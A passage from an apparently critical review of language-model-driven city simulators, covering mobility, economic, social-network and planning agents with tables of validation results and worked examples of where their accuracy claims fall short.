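CityBehavEx moves nearly all the language model's work to the time before the simulation starts. The model writes a pool of sample days, with each 15-minute block spent at home, at work or elsewhere. Known mobility laws limit what it can write. It also rates how well 1,000 pairs of profiles and days fit together, and Santos and colleagues use the ratings to train a much smaller model that scores new pairs. During the run, a formula chooses each agent's day:

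weight of a day the agent has lived before = times lived × e^(score / T)

weight of a new day = α × e^(score / T)

T controls how much the scores matter, and α controls how readily the agent tries something new. Suppose α is 1 and an agent has lived day A three times, day B once and day C never. If the scores are equal, the agent chooses A 60 per cent of the time and B and C 20 per cent each. If C's score is 0.7 × T higher than the others', its weight doubles and the agent chooses it a third of the time.

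Agents travel to fixed homes and workplaces. Their other destinations come from exploration and preferential return, the kind of formula that OpenCity's agents were tested against. The small model only narrows the types of place to those that suit each agent.

The platform simulated 100,000 agents for 75 days in 29 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The same run with prompted agents would have cost about $300,000, at four cents per agent per day.

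Santos and colleagues also tested CityBehavEx on populations larger than the 500 agents of the earlier comparison. They split the people in each dataset in half and used the first half as the reference sample. They then simulated as many agents as there were people in that half and compared the agents with the second half. The Nagoya data come from smartphones.

| Data | Trip length: simulation error (km) | Trip length: two real halves (km) | Radius of gyration: simulation error (km) | Radius of gyration: two real halves (km) |
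|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1,500 agents | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Shanghai, about 29,000 agents | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Nagoya, 50,000 agents | 4.3 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 0.1 |
| Nagoya with 15 disaster days, 25,000 agents | 7.0 | 0.2 | 10.5 | 0.2 |

The paper says the simulation often matches real data about as well as two real samples match each other, but for these distances its error is at least three times the difference between real samples, and usually much more. It also calls the alignment in the disaster data strong, although the error in trip length there was 7 km.

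Most of the accuracy seems to come from the fitted part. When the team removed the module that creates profiles, including homes and workplaces, the error in trip length rose from 1.9 to 21.3 km in Shanghai and from 4.3 to 29.4 km in Nagoya. By default, that module takes its commuting distances from the same datasets, so the test is not fully independent. The team did not remove the small scoring model or run a conventional mobility model on the same data, so it is unclear how much the language-based parts add.

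The agents were less accurate at reproducing behaviour that the team had fitted less closely. The Paris agents used cars for 58 per cent of trips, compared with 37 per cent in reality. Santos and colleagues also found that agents tended to choose suitable activities in the wrong neighbourhoods.

### Starting from a census population

GenWorld first fits its population to data. Li and colleagues know how many people of each age and of each gender live in each census tract in Higashihiroshima, and they need the number for each combination of age and gender. They start with a neutral table and repeatedly scale its rows and columns until both sets of totals match. Suppose a tract has 60 younger and 40 older people, of whom 45 are men and 55 are women. Scaling the rows gives 30 younger men, 30 younger women, 20 older men and 20 older women. Scaling the columns then gives 27, 33, 18 and 22, which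 matches all the totals.

The program then uses a gravity formula to assign workers to plots of land that suit their occupations. The simulated population matches the census closely, largely because of how the program builds it. Commuting is a harder test, and Li and colleagues compared it with the records of 7,525 phone users. The median commute was 10.1 km for simulated workers and 5.0 km for phone users, although the longest tenth of commutes began at about 19 km in both groups. The simulated city therefore has far too few short commutes, even though the team had tuned the formula's distance term to mobility data.

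Calling a language model every 15 minutes for 200,000 residents would take 19.2 million calls per simulated day. GenWorld instead queries the model beforehand. For activity choices, it groups residents by three age bands and nine occupations and treats weekdays and weekends separately, which makes 54 combinations. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, scored the possible activities for each combination ten times, and the average scores were turned into probabilities. If there were only two options, with average scores of 6 for shopping and 2 for a clinic visit, a resident would go shopping 75 per cent of the time.

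During the run, the program looks up these probabilities in about half a millionth of a second. On average, more than 7,000 residents share each set of preferences, and a 20-year-old office worker has the same preferences as a 60-year-old one.

The daily schedules match Japan's time-use survey well, but the program draws activity start times and durations from that survey. Li and colleagues did not compare GenWorld's trips with those of prompted agents or a conventional mobility model, or check the stored preferences against fresh replies from Gemma.

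### What fitted agents can still decide

Fitting data to a simulator improves the behaviour that the data cover. It also leaves less for the language model to decide when conditions change. Suppose a city makes its trains free:

| Simulator | What chooses trips during the run | What happens when trains become free |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCity | A language model, with a shared prompt for each group | Agents can change their plans if the modeller adds the new fare to the prompts. |
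| CityReal | A language model with tuned instructions, and a gravity formula for places | Agents consider cost and may switch to the train, but the search tuned their instructions under the old fares. |
| CityBehavEx | Formulas, with scores from a small model | Agents with cars still drive whenever a trip is too long to walk or cycle, because their rule ignores price. |
| GenWorld | Stored probabilities and fixed rules | Agents choose the same activities as before, because the stored probabilities do not depend on fares. |

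A modeller can restore some flexibility by querying the language model again before the run. CityBehavEx allows this for holidays and disasters, and a modeller could also request sample days for a city with free trains. Planners could read those days and reject the odd ones, which they couldn't do with millions of separate decisions. But agents could not respond to anything the sample days left out, so if those days didn't cover overcrowding, nobody would go back to driving when the free trains filled up.

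Fixed rules can also replace the reaction a city wants to study. In one software test, Li and colleagues simulated a warning at 15:00 on a weekday, and a rule sent all 1,000 agents home. Every agent was home by the 15:00 check and stayed there for the rest of the day.

How much a city loses by keeping agents' behaviour fixed depends on how accurate the language model's reactions were. Prompted agents could respond to free trains, but AgentSociety's agents got the length of ordinary trips in Paris wrong by almost 15 km. If a simulator shows 6 per cent of drivers switching to the train, the result looks credible whether or not it is right, whereas a simulator that shows no response is at least obviously incomplete.

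Ordinary changes in conditions, such as rain, offer an easy way to test whether simulated agents respond as people do. Bougie and colleagues simulated Shibuya under cloud and under rain, and in the rain the agents moved from parks and streets to indoor places and areas near the station. They present this as an example of how planners could test scenarios, but they don't compare it with real rainy days. They could have tried, since it rains in Tokyo throughout the year and they already had smartphone data on crowds in Shibuya.

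## Simulating economic life, social influence and emergencies

Cities want to know how residents would respond to a new tax, a rumour or a hurricane. In these cases, one person's response changes the situation for others. If many households spend less, shops cut prices and wages, which gives other households a reason to spend less too. The claim that many agents together reproduce a real city's patterns is harder to test here than for travel, because few cities have records that isolate the effect of a tax or a rumour.

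### Monthly choices in a small economy

UGI's economic agents draw on EconAgent, another Tsinghua system. Li, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *EconAgent*, simulated 100 households for 240 months. Each household has an age, a job and a wage chosen to resemble the United States in 2018. Every month runs as follows:

1. The program writes each household a prompt with its expected pay, last month's spending and tax, its savings, the price of goods and the interest rate. In the published example, a 40-year-old professional athlete learns that he can expect $84,144.58 this month, less than before because of "deflation of the labor market".
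2. The language model, GPT-3.5, replies with two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the household's willingness to work and the other is the share of its money that it will spend. A willingness of 0.9 gives the household a 90 per cent chance of working.
3. Each working household earns its wage and produces 168 units of goods, one for each hour.
4. A tax authority collects income tax at the 2018 federal rates and divides the revenue equally among all households.
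5. The households shop in random order until everyone has bought what they want or the goods run out.
6. The program compares demand with the stock of goods. If demand is 25 per cent above the stock, the price rises by a random amount of up to 2 per cent and wages by up to 1 per cent. A surplus lowers both in the same way.

Once a year a bank sets the interest rate with the Taylor rule, a standard formula for central banks. With the settings that the team used, it is

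interest rate = 3% + 0.5 × (inflation − 2%) + 0.5 × (4% − unemployment)

The bank charges 4 per cent when inflation and unemployment are both 4 per cent, and zero, the lowest rate possible, when there is no inflation and unemployment is 8 per cent. The prompt also includes the previous month's exchange, and every quarter the model writes a short reflection on the economy that informs its later choices.

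Li and colleagues checked the results against two long-observed economic regularities. The *Phillips curve* is the tendency of wages to grow more slowly when unemployment is high. *Okun's law* is the tendency of output to shrink when unemployment rises. The simulation reproduced both, with correlations of −0.62 and −0.92 respectively. Unemployment mostly stayed between 2 and 12 per cent, and after the third year inflation stayed between −5 and 5 per cent. Simulated economies run on older hand-written rules swung much more widely, and their wages tended to grow faster when unemployment was high.

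The match with Okun's law reveals little about the agents, because it follows from the program's arithmetic. The program calculates real output as the number of working households times 168 times a fixed price, and unemployment as the share of households not working. If unemployment rises from 4 to 8 per cent, the number of workers per 100 households falls from 96 to 92 and output falls by about 4 per cent, even if the agents decide whether to work by tossing coins.

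The Phillips curve is a better test. When fewer households work, they produce fewer goods, and the shortage pushes wages up. Wages tend to fall only if households cut their spending by more than output drops. EconAgent's households did, which the team attributes to the model's understanding that people should be careful with money when work is scarce. But the prompts helped, because they describe the economy in words such as "deflation" and "unemployed", and the model's training text probably contained many explanations of how people behave in a recession.

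The simulated economy also has no firms, so nobody can lose a job. A household is out of work only if it declines to work, and it receives a new offer the next month. In the most ambitious test, the team added one sentence to the prompts from March 2020 onwards, telling households that the government had declared a national emergency over COVID-19. Unemployment jumped, as it did in reality, although the numbers did not match. But the simulated households chose to stay at home, while many real workers lost their jobs because restaurants and shops closed. GPT-3.5's training data also probably included accounts of those job losses. A city could not use this simulation to find out what a factory closure would do.

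*Shachi* and its successors have since made such experiments easier to repeat. *Shachi* (2025) describes a rerun of EconAgent's economy with several language models in place of the original. Output, unemployment and inflation changed during every run, but the emergent behaviour differed between models. Li and colleagues claim only to reproduce known regularities, and write that agents would need to react more realistically to small policy changes before economists could use them for forecasting.

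### How messages, emotions and attitudes spread

In social simulations, agents exchange messages rather than money. *S³* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) builds two simulated social networks from real accounts, their links and their posts, one on gender discrimination with 8,563 users and another on nuclear energy with 17,945. Few accounts listed personal details, so language models guessed each user's age, gender and occupation from their posts and descriptions. In tests on public datasets, the models guessed gender correctly 71 per cent of the time, and their age guesses were off by 7.5 years on average.

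A message travels along the links from an account to its followers. When it arrives, the program gives the language model the user's profile, their current state and the messages in their memory, which favours recent, relevant and well-sourced posts. The model then updates three things:

- the user's emotion, which is calm, moderate or intense, and fades over time
- the user's attitude to the issue, which is positive or negative
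- the user's behaviour, which is to forward the message, write a new post or do nothing.

The followers of anyone who forwards or writes then receive the message, and the cycle repeats.

The team simulated how people reacted to the news in January 2022 that a mother of eight had been found chained in the Chinese city of Xuzhou, and to Japan's decision to release nuclear wastewater into the sea. The simulation reproduced two separate peaks of emotion in the first case, and a sudden drop in support for nuclear energy followed by a slow recovery in the second.

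For individual users, the agents predicted the next emotion correctly 71.8 per cent of the time, the initial attitude 74.3 per cent and the change in attitude 83.9 per cent. They correctly predicted whether a user would pass on the news in 66.2 per cent of cases on gender discrimination and 69.5 per cent on nuclear energy. These scores are hard to judge because the team does not report how accurate it would be to always guess the most common answer. For example, if 80 per cent of users never pass anything on, always guessing that a user won't would be right 80 per cent of the time.

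The comparison with older models is easier to interpret. In the *linear threshold* model, people pass on a message once enough of the accounts they follow have done so. In the *independent cascade* model, each person who shares a message has one chance to persuade each follower. NDCN is a neural network that the team trained on half of the real data.

| What spread | S³: mean squared error (lower is better) | Best older model |
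|---|---|---|
| News about nuclear energy | 0.103 | 0.075 (independent cascade) |
| News about gender discrimination | 0.051 | 0.065 (linear threshold) |
| Opinions | 0.182 | 0.060 (NDCN) |
| Emotions | 0.051 | 0.060 (NDCN) |

Each approach won twice. S³ did well on emotions without training on the earlier part of the curve, which is an advantage for a new event. But a formula that runs in seconds forecast how far news would travel about as well as S³ did. All the models had correlations above 0.96 with the real spread of news, but this score is easy to get because the measure was a running total of people who had heard the news, which can only rise and then flatten.

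Gao and colleagues also left out automated and inactive accounts, although they note that these are common on real platforms. Automated accounts may matter a great deal in the spread of a rumour, since their owners often create them for that purpose. Simulating every user is also impractical, so a later system, *GA-S³* (2025), uses agents that each represent a group of users.

### AgentSociety's social experiments

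AgentSociety combines economic and social agents with the trip model that Santos and colleagues tested in Paris and Shanghai. Piao and colleagues first published four social experiments and added a fifth in a revision of April 2026:

| Experiment | Agents | Groups compared | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisation over gun control | Not stated | Free discussion; persuasive messages from the agent's own side; persuasive messages from the other side | 39% grew more extreme in free discussion and 52% with messages from their own side. With messages from the other side, 89% grew more moderate and 11% switched sides. | The theory of echo chambers |
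| Inflammatory messages about the Xuzhou case | Hundreds | Neutral messages; inflammatory messages; the same with accounts suspended; the same with links cut | Inflammatory messages spread further. Suspending accounts contained them best. | Earlier research on how such messages spread |
| Basic income in Texas | Not stated | No payment; $1,000 a month for everyone | Spending rose and depression scores fell. | The direction of the results of a real trial |
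| Hurricane Dorian in Columbia, South Carolina | 1,000 | Before, during and after the storm | The share of people travelling fell from 70–90% to about 30%, then recovered. | Measured daily trips |
| Low-carbon travel in Beijing | 200 | Campaigns by six research teams; no campaign | All six campaigns cut emissions from travel. | Earlier research on social norms |

The team compared only the hurricane experiment with a series of measurements. For basic income, they checked whether spending and depression moved in the same direction as in the trial, but did not compare the size of the changes. The other three experiments show that the agents behave as some theories predict, but the model may have learned those theories from its training text.

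Suspending an account contained the spread better, which is unsurprising because it removes all the account's links at once, while the other measure removes only the link that carried the offending message. A platform would also want to know how many harmless posts each measure blocked.

The basic income experiment is an easy test, because people with an extra $1,000 a month will almost certainly spend more. The simulation also gives the money to everyone, which in a real city could raise rents and prices. A trial gives it to only some residents and leaves the economy around them much the same, so agreement with the trial cannot show that the simulation handles those effects correctly.

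The hurricane experiment has the best data, but its dates are confusing. Piao and colleagues treat 31 August to 2 September 2019 as the days of landfall, and both real and simulated trips fell around then. But the storm reached the Bahamas on 1 September and passed the coast of South Carolina on 5 September, when the agents were already returning to normal, and Columbia lies well inland. The days treated as landfall were also the Labor Day weekend, when many Americans don't commute, so some of the fall in real trips may have come from the holiday. Running the same nine days without storm warnings would show how much of the simulated fall the warnings caused. The team also rescaled both series before comparing them, so the comparison tests the timing and shape of the dip but not the number of trips.

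### Twelve million households

*S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), from the University of Hong Kong and other institutions, describes a much larger simulation. The researchers built 500 million household profiles from survey data and ran an experiment on 12 million of them. The households have no location and don't interact, so it is not a city simulator, but the experiment shows what happens when a language model makes economic choices for a very large population.

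It is fast because it uses a small model that chooses from a list instead of writing an answer. The main model, YN-mini, has 421 million parameters and was trained on 2.9 million examples from household surveys. Making 24 million choices and calculating a year of accounts for each took about four hours on fourteen processors.

YN-mini correctly predicted 74.6 per cent of those households' survey answers that it had not already seen. Always guessing the most common answer to each question would have been right 71.8 per cent of the time, and none of the other 13 models that took the full test, including GPT-6 Luna, beat that baseline. Several did beat it on a second score, which gives rare answers the same weight as common ones. That score matters for a simulation because a population in which everyone gave the most common answer would be quite accurate but completely uniform.

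In the main experiment, each household could put off a purchase or borrow to pay for half or all of it. When the price and the credit limit both increased from 20,000 to 30,000 yuan, average spending over the year rose by 2,887 yuan and the share of households that defaulted rose by 1.7 percentage points. But all 2,364,307 households headed by someone aged 65 or over put off the purchase at both prices.

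The likely reason is that the program always picks the option the model rates most probable. If the model gave each older household a 20 per cent chance of buying, a realistic simulation would include about 470,000 such purchases, but this program would produce none. Li and colleagues advise testing the age pattern against real demand before using it for forecasts.

The language of the prompt also had a large effect. In a smaller test based on 207 survey records, the same kind of change raised average spending by 17,148 yuan with English prompts and by 1,194 yuan with Chinese prompts.

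In a separate study, the team compared the models' forecasts with the real spending of 1,060 Chinese households in 2018, when the government cut income tax. The most accurate, a larger model named YN-master-9B, had an average error only 2 per cent smaller than that from assuming each household would spend what it had spent before. It predicted average spending of 79,746 yuan, but households actually spent an average of 99,301 yuan.

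The team then simulated each household with and without the tax cut, which was worth about 221 yuan per household over the period. With the cut, households simulated by YN-master-9B, the model with the smallest average error, spent 904 yuan less. Few economists would expect that, although the study did not measure the true effect. Households simulated by a smaller model with a larger average error spent 503 yuan more. A finance ministry that chose the model with the smallest error would therefore have got the stranger estimate of the tax cut's effect.

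Larger panels don't solve these problems, because adding households doesn't supply the missing knowledge about any one of them. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) describes a related problem with profiles. Separate surveys cover people's income, health and opinions, so nobody can reconstruct from them how the three go together in one person.

### Agents built from interviews

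One response is to start with real people. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An automated voice interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their childhood, work, family and views on society. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes), a personality test, five games for real money and five psychology experiments.

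For each participant, the researchers put the interview transcript into a language model's prompt and asked the model to answer as that person. In the current version of the study the model is Claude Opus 5.5. People don't always answer the same question in the same way, so the participants repeated everything two weeks later, and their consistency serves as a benchmark. These are the results on the General Social Survey:

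| Source of the answers | Share matching the person's first answers | Relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given only demographics, such as age, gender and race | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

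Newer papers often cite this work for a figure of 85 per cent, which comes from its first version. One example is *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates how Canadian adults judge their country's AI strategy. The figure uses the scale in the right-hand column, on which always giving the most common answer would score 75. It does not mean that the agents gave the right answer 85 per cent of the time.

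Most city simulators give their agents a short profile instead of an interview, so the second row applies to them. On these questions, an agent that knows only a person's demographics is barely better than no agent at all. Interviews help considerably, and shorter ones might be enough. Randomly removing 80 per cent of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

The interviews did not help to predict how much money participants would share, entrust to others or contribute in the five games. The agents' errors were about as large with an interview as without one, and no smaller than the errors from predicting the average choice for everyone. The agents also tended to choose the highest-earning option more than the participants did. A simulation of a tax or fare change depends more on choices like these than on survey opinions.

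The agents also exaggerated the effects of the experiments. Agents given only demographics showed a median effect 8.2 times as large as the participants did, and agents given interviews and surveys showed one 4.9 times as large. The agents got the order of the five effects nearly right, but five experiments are too few to generalise from. Still, a council that tested two leaflets on such agents might learn which one works better, but it should not trust the size of the difference.

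Results are better for whole groups than for individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that forecasts the distribution of a demographic group's answers without interviews. It got the direction of differences between groups right in 84.3 per cent of cases, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model that used demographics. This gain is useful to a city that wants to know whether young or old residents are more likely to support a plan. However, the system still forecasts only opinions, and a group's average opinion shows little of the variety within it.

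### When residents are too alike

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) studied how models flatten differences within groups by comparing four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. They argue that because training rewards a model for producing the most likely text, it drifts towards a typical member of a group and loses differences such as those between Black and white women.

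The researchers also found that the models often portrayed a group as outsiders see it. They asked people to write about their own lives and others to imagine those lives. When the models answered questions about life in a group as a person with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' versions in 18 of 24 comparisons. When asked about immigration in that role, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border. Giving the model a name instead of a group label, or making its word choice more random, reduced these problems but did not remove them.

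The models in that study date from 2023, but the problem persists in newer ones. Park and colleagues found that the spread (standard deviation) of answers from agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 was 70 per cent of the participants' when the agents had only demographics, and 87 per cent when they had interviews and surveys. The older GPT-4o showed little of this narrowing with demographics alone, so the problem does not shrink steadily as models improve.

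A small example shows why spread matters for policy. Suppose ten households have the following amounts left each month after rent, food and other essentials:

$10, $20, $30, $60, $80, $100, $120, $140, $200, $240

Suppose a group of households has an average of $100 to spare each month. The city plans a fare rise that will cost each household $35 a month, and three of them can't afford it. A simulator gets the average right but pulls every household towards it, leaving 70 per cent of the real spread. A household with $10 to spare then appears to have 100 − 0.7 × 90 = $37, enough to cover the rise.

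| Population | Three poorest households | Average left after the fare rise | Households that can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | $10, $20, $30 | $65 | 3 |
| Simulated with 87% of the spread | $22, $30, $39 | $65 | 2 |
| Simulated with 70% of the spread | $37, $44, $51 | $65 | 0 |

Both simulations would pass a check of the average, but the last one would lead the council to believe that everyone can cope. The percentages come from survey answers, so the narrowing could be larger or smaller for simulated incomes or travel habits. Planners can guard against part of the problem by taking incomes from a census instead of having the model generate them, but this would not correct simulated behaviour, such as how many people skip meals to pay for the bus. Checking how many agents fall below a threshold, as well as the average, would help with both incomes and behaviour.

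### Agents that are too mild for a crisis

People who behave in extreme ways matter most in an emergency, so a simulation of a riot or an evacuation needs people who push, lie, loot or refuse to leave. Companies train chatbots to be polite, helpful and harmless, which teaches the language models to avoid acting like some of these people. *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (2023) raised this problem early, arguing that a simulator has to depict people with bad values too, since without them there would be no problems for it to reveal.

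*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review, attributes agents' excessive mildness both to the pull towards typical text, which also causes flattening, and to the later training that makes a model safe and agreeable. According to the review, agents with such training often suppress partisan, hostile or rule-breaking behaviour in both words and actions. It also warns that researchers may mistake the resulting harmony for a finding about society.

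*Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) also ran into this difficulty. The paper tried to correct for the model's harmlessness, but cautioned that its agents might still behave unrealistically. It described them as highly rational and warned that their behaviour might grow more uniform in long simulations.

These sources serve mainly as warnings, because none of them compares simulated panic or crime with records of a real event. AgentSociety's results provide some indirect evidence about how realistic its agents are. In the gun control experiment, every agent that received messages from the other side either grew more moderate or switched sides, which is hard to imagine in a real argument about guns. All six environmental campaigns in Beijing also succeeded. In interviews about the Xuzhou case, agents mainly said they had passed on inflammatory messages out of sympathy, worry and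 a sense of duty. Real users may do so for those reasons, but some also enjoy the outrage or profit from it.

Although agents can be mild, those in the money games were more self-interested than people. A language model may give agreeable replies in conversation but calculating ones when a prompt presents a choice in numbers. The form of the prompt could therefore affect whether simulated residents leaving a flooded district offer others a lift or keep the seats for their luggage.

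Overly mild agents would probably lead emergency planners to consistently underestimate how hard an evacuation will be. If agents leave when told to, take the assigned road and don't turn back for a relative or a pet, the simulated evacuation will finish sooner than a real one. Its shelters will also seem calmer than real ones, and the city may send too few buses and staff.

A modeller can make some personas fearful, distrustful or aggressive, or use a model with less safety training. But the modeller is then deciding how many residents panic, much as earlier modellers wrote rules by hand. Records from past disasters could provide a better number, such as the share of households that stayed despite an order to leave.

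## Agents that draw plans and advise on policy

UGI's developers promise simulation agents that forecast what residents will do and decision-making agents that advise the city on what to do. Xu and colleagues write that their agents can plan transport systems and assist policy-making, but the two decision-making agents they design each advise a single resident, one on places to visit and the other on scheduling errands. For economic policy, they propose that officials simulate several options and compare the results, so the advice would come from a person reading forecasts.

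Researchers can check a forecast against what people did, but to check advice they have to score its consequences, which means choosing a measure and a baseline for comparison. Several groups have built agents that recommend what a city should do, and the value of their results depends largely on who or what did the scoring.

### Models that run traffic signals

Traffic signals are the easiest case because almost everyone agrees that shorter queues are better. *LLMLight* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to control the signals at each junction. A program counts the stopped and approaching cars in every lane and puts the counts into a prompt, with instructions to favour long queues and give less weight to distant cars. The model writes a short analysis and picks one of four green phases, for traffic going straight or turning left on either the north–south or the east–west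 road. The green lasts 30 seconds, followed by a short yellow and an all-red pause, before the process repeats. In one published example, seven cars were waiting to turn left from the north and south and five were waiting to go straight on the east–west road, and the model gave the green to the left-turning cars.

General-purpose models varied widely at this job. On traffic data from the Chinese city of Jinan, the average trip took 275 seconds with GPT-4 and 537 with ChatGPT-3.5, which was worse than signals on a fixed timetable (482). The team therefore trained smaller models in three stages:

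1. GPT-4 ran simulated junctions and wrote down its reasons.
2. A separate neural network, trained by reinforcement learning to estimate future queues, picked out GPT-4's best decisions, and the small model learned to imitate them.
3. The small model answered the same prompt several times, and further training made the answers that the network rated higher more probable.

A successor lets junctions take account of one another. In Yuan, Lai and Liu (2025), in *CoLLMLight*, each model also reads the queues at neighbouring junctions. If no neighbouring lane is congested, it simply picks a phase. If several are, it first predicts what each choice would do to the surrounding roads. The team trained all the learning controllers on invented traffic at 16 junctions and tested them on data from three real cities. The scores came from CityFlow, a conventional traffic simulator. These are the average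 travel times in seconds for one dataset from each city:

| Controller | Jinan (12 junctions) | Hangzhou (16 junctions) | New York (196 junctions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | 482 | 616 | 1,536 |
| Max-Pressure, a simple rule | 283 | 325 | 1,223 |
| Advanced-CoLight, reinforcement learning | 414 | 428 | 1,038 |
| LLMLight | 275 | 312 | 1,187 |
| CoLLMLight | 276 | 304 | 921 |

Most of the improvement over a fixed timetable comes from responding to queues at all, which Max-Pressure does without any training. The better language model saves a further 3 per cent in Jinan and 7 per cent in Hangzhou. It saves 25 per cent in New York, where junctions affect one another more.

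The language models also performed better on unfamiliar streets. With Advanced-CoLight, a reinforcement learning method, trips in Jinan averaged 275 seconds when Lai and colleagues trained it on Jinan's own traffic, but 414 seconds when they trained it on the invented junctions. Language models have less of an advantage where reinforcement learning has suitable training data. In a test described in *OracleTSC* (2026), trips averaged 595 seconds when Llama 3 8B had no special training, compared with 100 to 120 seconds for reinforcement learning. Special training closed most of the gap.

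A language model can also explain its choices. Lai and colleagues showed a model's reasoning and decisions in five traffic situations to four traffic police officers, nine experienced drivers and two AI specialists, who all approved of them. That is encouraging, but five cases are too few to reliably reveal occasional mistakes. If one decision in twenty were bad, a random set of five would contain no bad ones about 77 per cent of the time. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) reports that a controller broke its constraints at a similar rate, 4.8 per cent, after its developers removed the safety filter that checked the model's choices.

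Evidence from real streets is scarce. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Traffic-R1* that their model manages signals used by more than 55,000 drivers a day, and that it has cut average queues by more than 5 per cent and halved operators' workload. A school holiday or a nearby road closure could also change queues by 5 per cent, so a city would need to know which weeks or junctions the developers compared.

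*Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 families of transport agents released up to August 2026. Fourteen could act, observe the result and change a later decision in response. Researchers had tested thirteen of these only in simulation and one in a controlled real-world trial, and none had evidence of sustained routine use. The reviewers did not accept the word "deployment" as evidence by itself. They recommend using language models to interpret and explain information and to coordinate other programs, while specialist systems or accountable people keep control of forecasting, hard constraints and final decisions.

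### Simulated residents who negotiate a land-use plan

A land-use plan has no measure like queue length that suits everyone, because a family with a sick child and a student want different things nearby. Zhou and Jin (2024), in *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning*, respond by simulating the consultation. They took two Beijing districts, Huilongguan, a crowded commuter town, and Dahongmen, an older area that mixes housing with shops and warehouses. They kept the housing and the main green land and treated 42 other areas in each district as vacant. Each vacant area had to become one of eight things, such as a school, a clinic, an office area or a park. The process works like this:

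1. GPT-4V, a model that can read images, plays the planner. It studies a coloured map and drafts a plan.
2. GPT-3.5 plays 1,000 residents in each district, with profiles based on census data. Some represent vulnerable groups, such as elderly people living alone. Each resident lists the three to five land uses they need most.
3. In each of four communities, 50 residents comment on the draft while the others receive a summary. Different residents speak in the next round, and there are three rounds.
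4. The planner revises that community's part of the plan.

Formulas then score the plan. *Service* is the average share of five basic services, such as education and shopping, within 500 metres of a resident's home. *Ecology* is the share of residents living within 300 metres of a park or open space. *Satisfaction* is the average share of the needs a resident lists that can be met within 500 metres of home. For comparison, a team of eight professional planners from Britain and China drew plans for the same districts, as did a reinforcement-learning program that maximised service and ecology.

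| Plan drawn by | Huilongguan: service | Huilongguan: ecology | Huilongguan: satisfaction | Dahongmen: service | Dahongmen: ecology | Dahongmen: satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional planners | 0.756 | 0.468 | 0.650 | 0.717 | 0.527 | 0.631 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.773 | 0.747 | 0.708 | 0.671 | 0.880 | 0.566 |
| Simulated negotiation | 0.756 | 0.713 | 0.787 | 0.760 | 0.724 | 0.778 |

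The negotiated plans scored clearly higher than the professionals' plans on ecology and satisfaction. On service, they won in one district and tied in the other. However, the satisfaction score depends on needs that the simulated residents made up, and Zhou and Jin note that none of the rival methods took residents into account, so the professionals were scored on needs they didn't know about.

In Dahongmen, a plan that assigned land uses at random scored 0.690 for satisfaction, higher than the professionals. A random plan scatters each type of facility around the district, so most residents have something they want within 500 metres. The score does not account for whether a clinic is large enough, or for a railway line between the clinic and its patients, since the formula uses only straight-line distance.

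Zhou and Jin tested whether the negotiation helped. Replacing the residents' profiles with a single generic description lowered satisfaction and a similar score for vulnerable groups by 5 to 8 per cent, and removing the discussion lowered them by 4 to 6 per cent. This shows that the planner responds to what the agents say they want, but nobody asked real residents of Dahongmen whether they want the same things. Zhou and Jin also acknowledge leaving out land ownership, development costs and higher-level plans, so replacing a warehouse with a park cost nothing in the simulation.

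Zhou, Lin and Li (2024), members of the same team, hope in *Large language model empowered participatory urban planning* that cheap agents will improve public participation, although a council short of money might use them to replace public consultation. According to *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025), such studies suggest that language models can capture "the value pluralism inherent in real communities". But the disagreements in these experiments come from a language model's predictions of what an elderly person or a young parent wants. Given how much models understate the differences within groups, the real disagreements are probably wider.

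### Plans that simulated residents try out

Real residents often discover what is wrong with a plan only after living with it. In 2025 Yu Zheng and others, including members of the groups behind UGI and the Beijing negotiations, published a perspective in *Nature Computational Science* on language models in urban planning. They imagined simulated residents living in a proposed plan so that planners could evaluate and refine it. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already built a working version, *LiPUP-MA*, which they first called Cyclical Urban Planning.

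The test sites were an industrial district in Beijing and Adlershof in Berlin, each about two kilometres across. In each cycle, the AgentSociety simulator runs 300 residents through one day in the district. After every trip, the language model writes the resident's comments on the starting point, destination and journey, and the program attaches them to places on the map. A planner agent then looks for clusters of complaints, inspects maps, measures distances and tries out changes. It may change at most 30 per cent of the areas open to change. The revised plan goes back to the simulated residents, and the cycle repeats.

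In one example, agents described an industrial corridor in Beijing as accessible and useful but short of shade, places to rest and small social spaces. The planner turned three industrial plots into a park, a recreation area and offices.

The team scored the plans in two ways. The formula score averages service, ecology and satisfaction with listed needs, much as in the earlier Beijing study. For the living score, a language model reads each resident's simulated day and rates the district from 1 to 5.

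| Plan | Beijing: formula score | Beijing: living score | Berlin: formula score | Berlin: living score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.404 | 2.57 | 0.390 | 2.57 |
| Random changes | 0.426 | 2.54 | 0.457 | 2.58 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.554 | 2.60 | 0.478 | 2.89 |
| Negotiation, as in the earlier Beijing study | 0.522 | 2.61 | 0.472 | 2.91 |
| Three cycles of living and planning | 0.761 | 2.69 | 0.679 | 3.12 |

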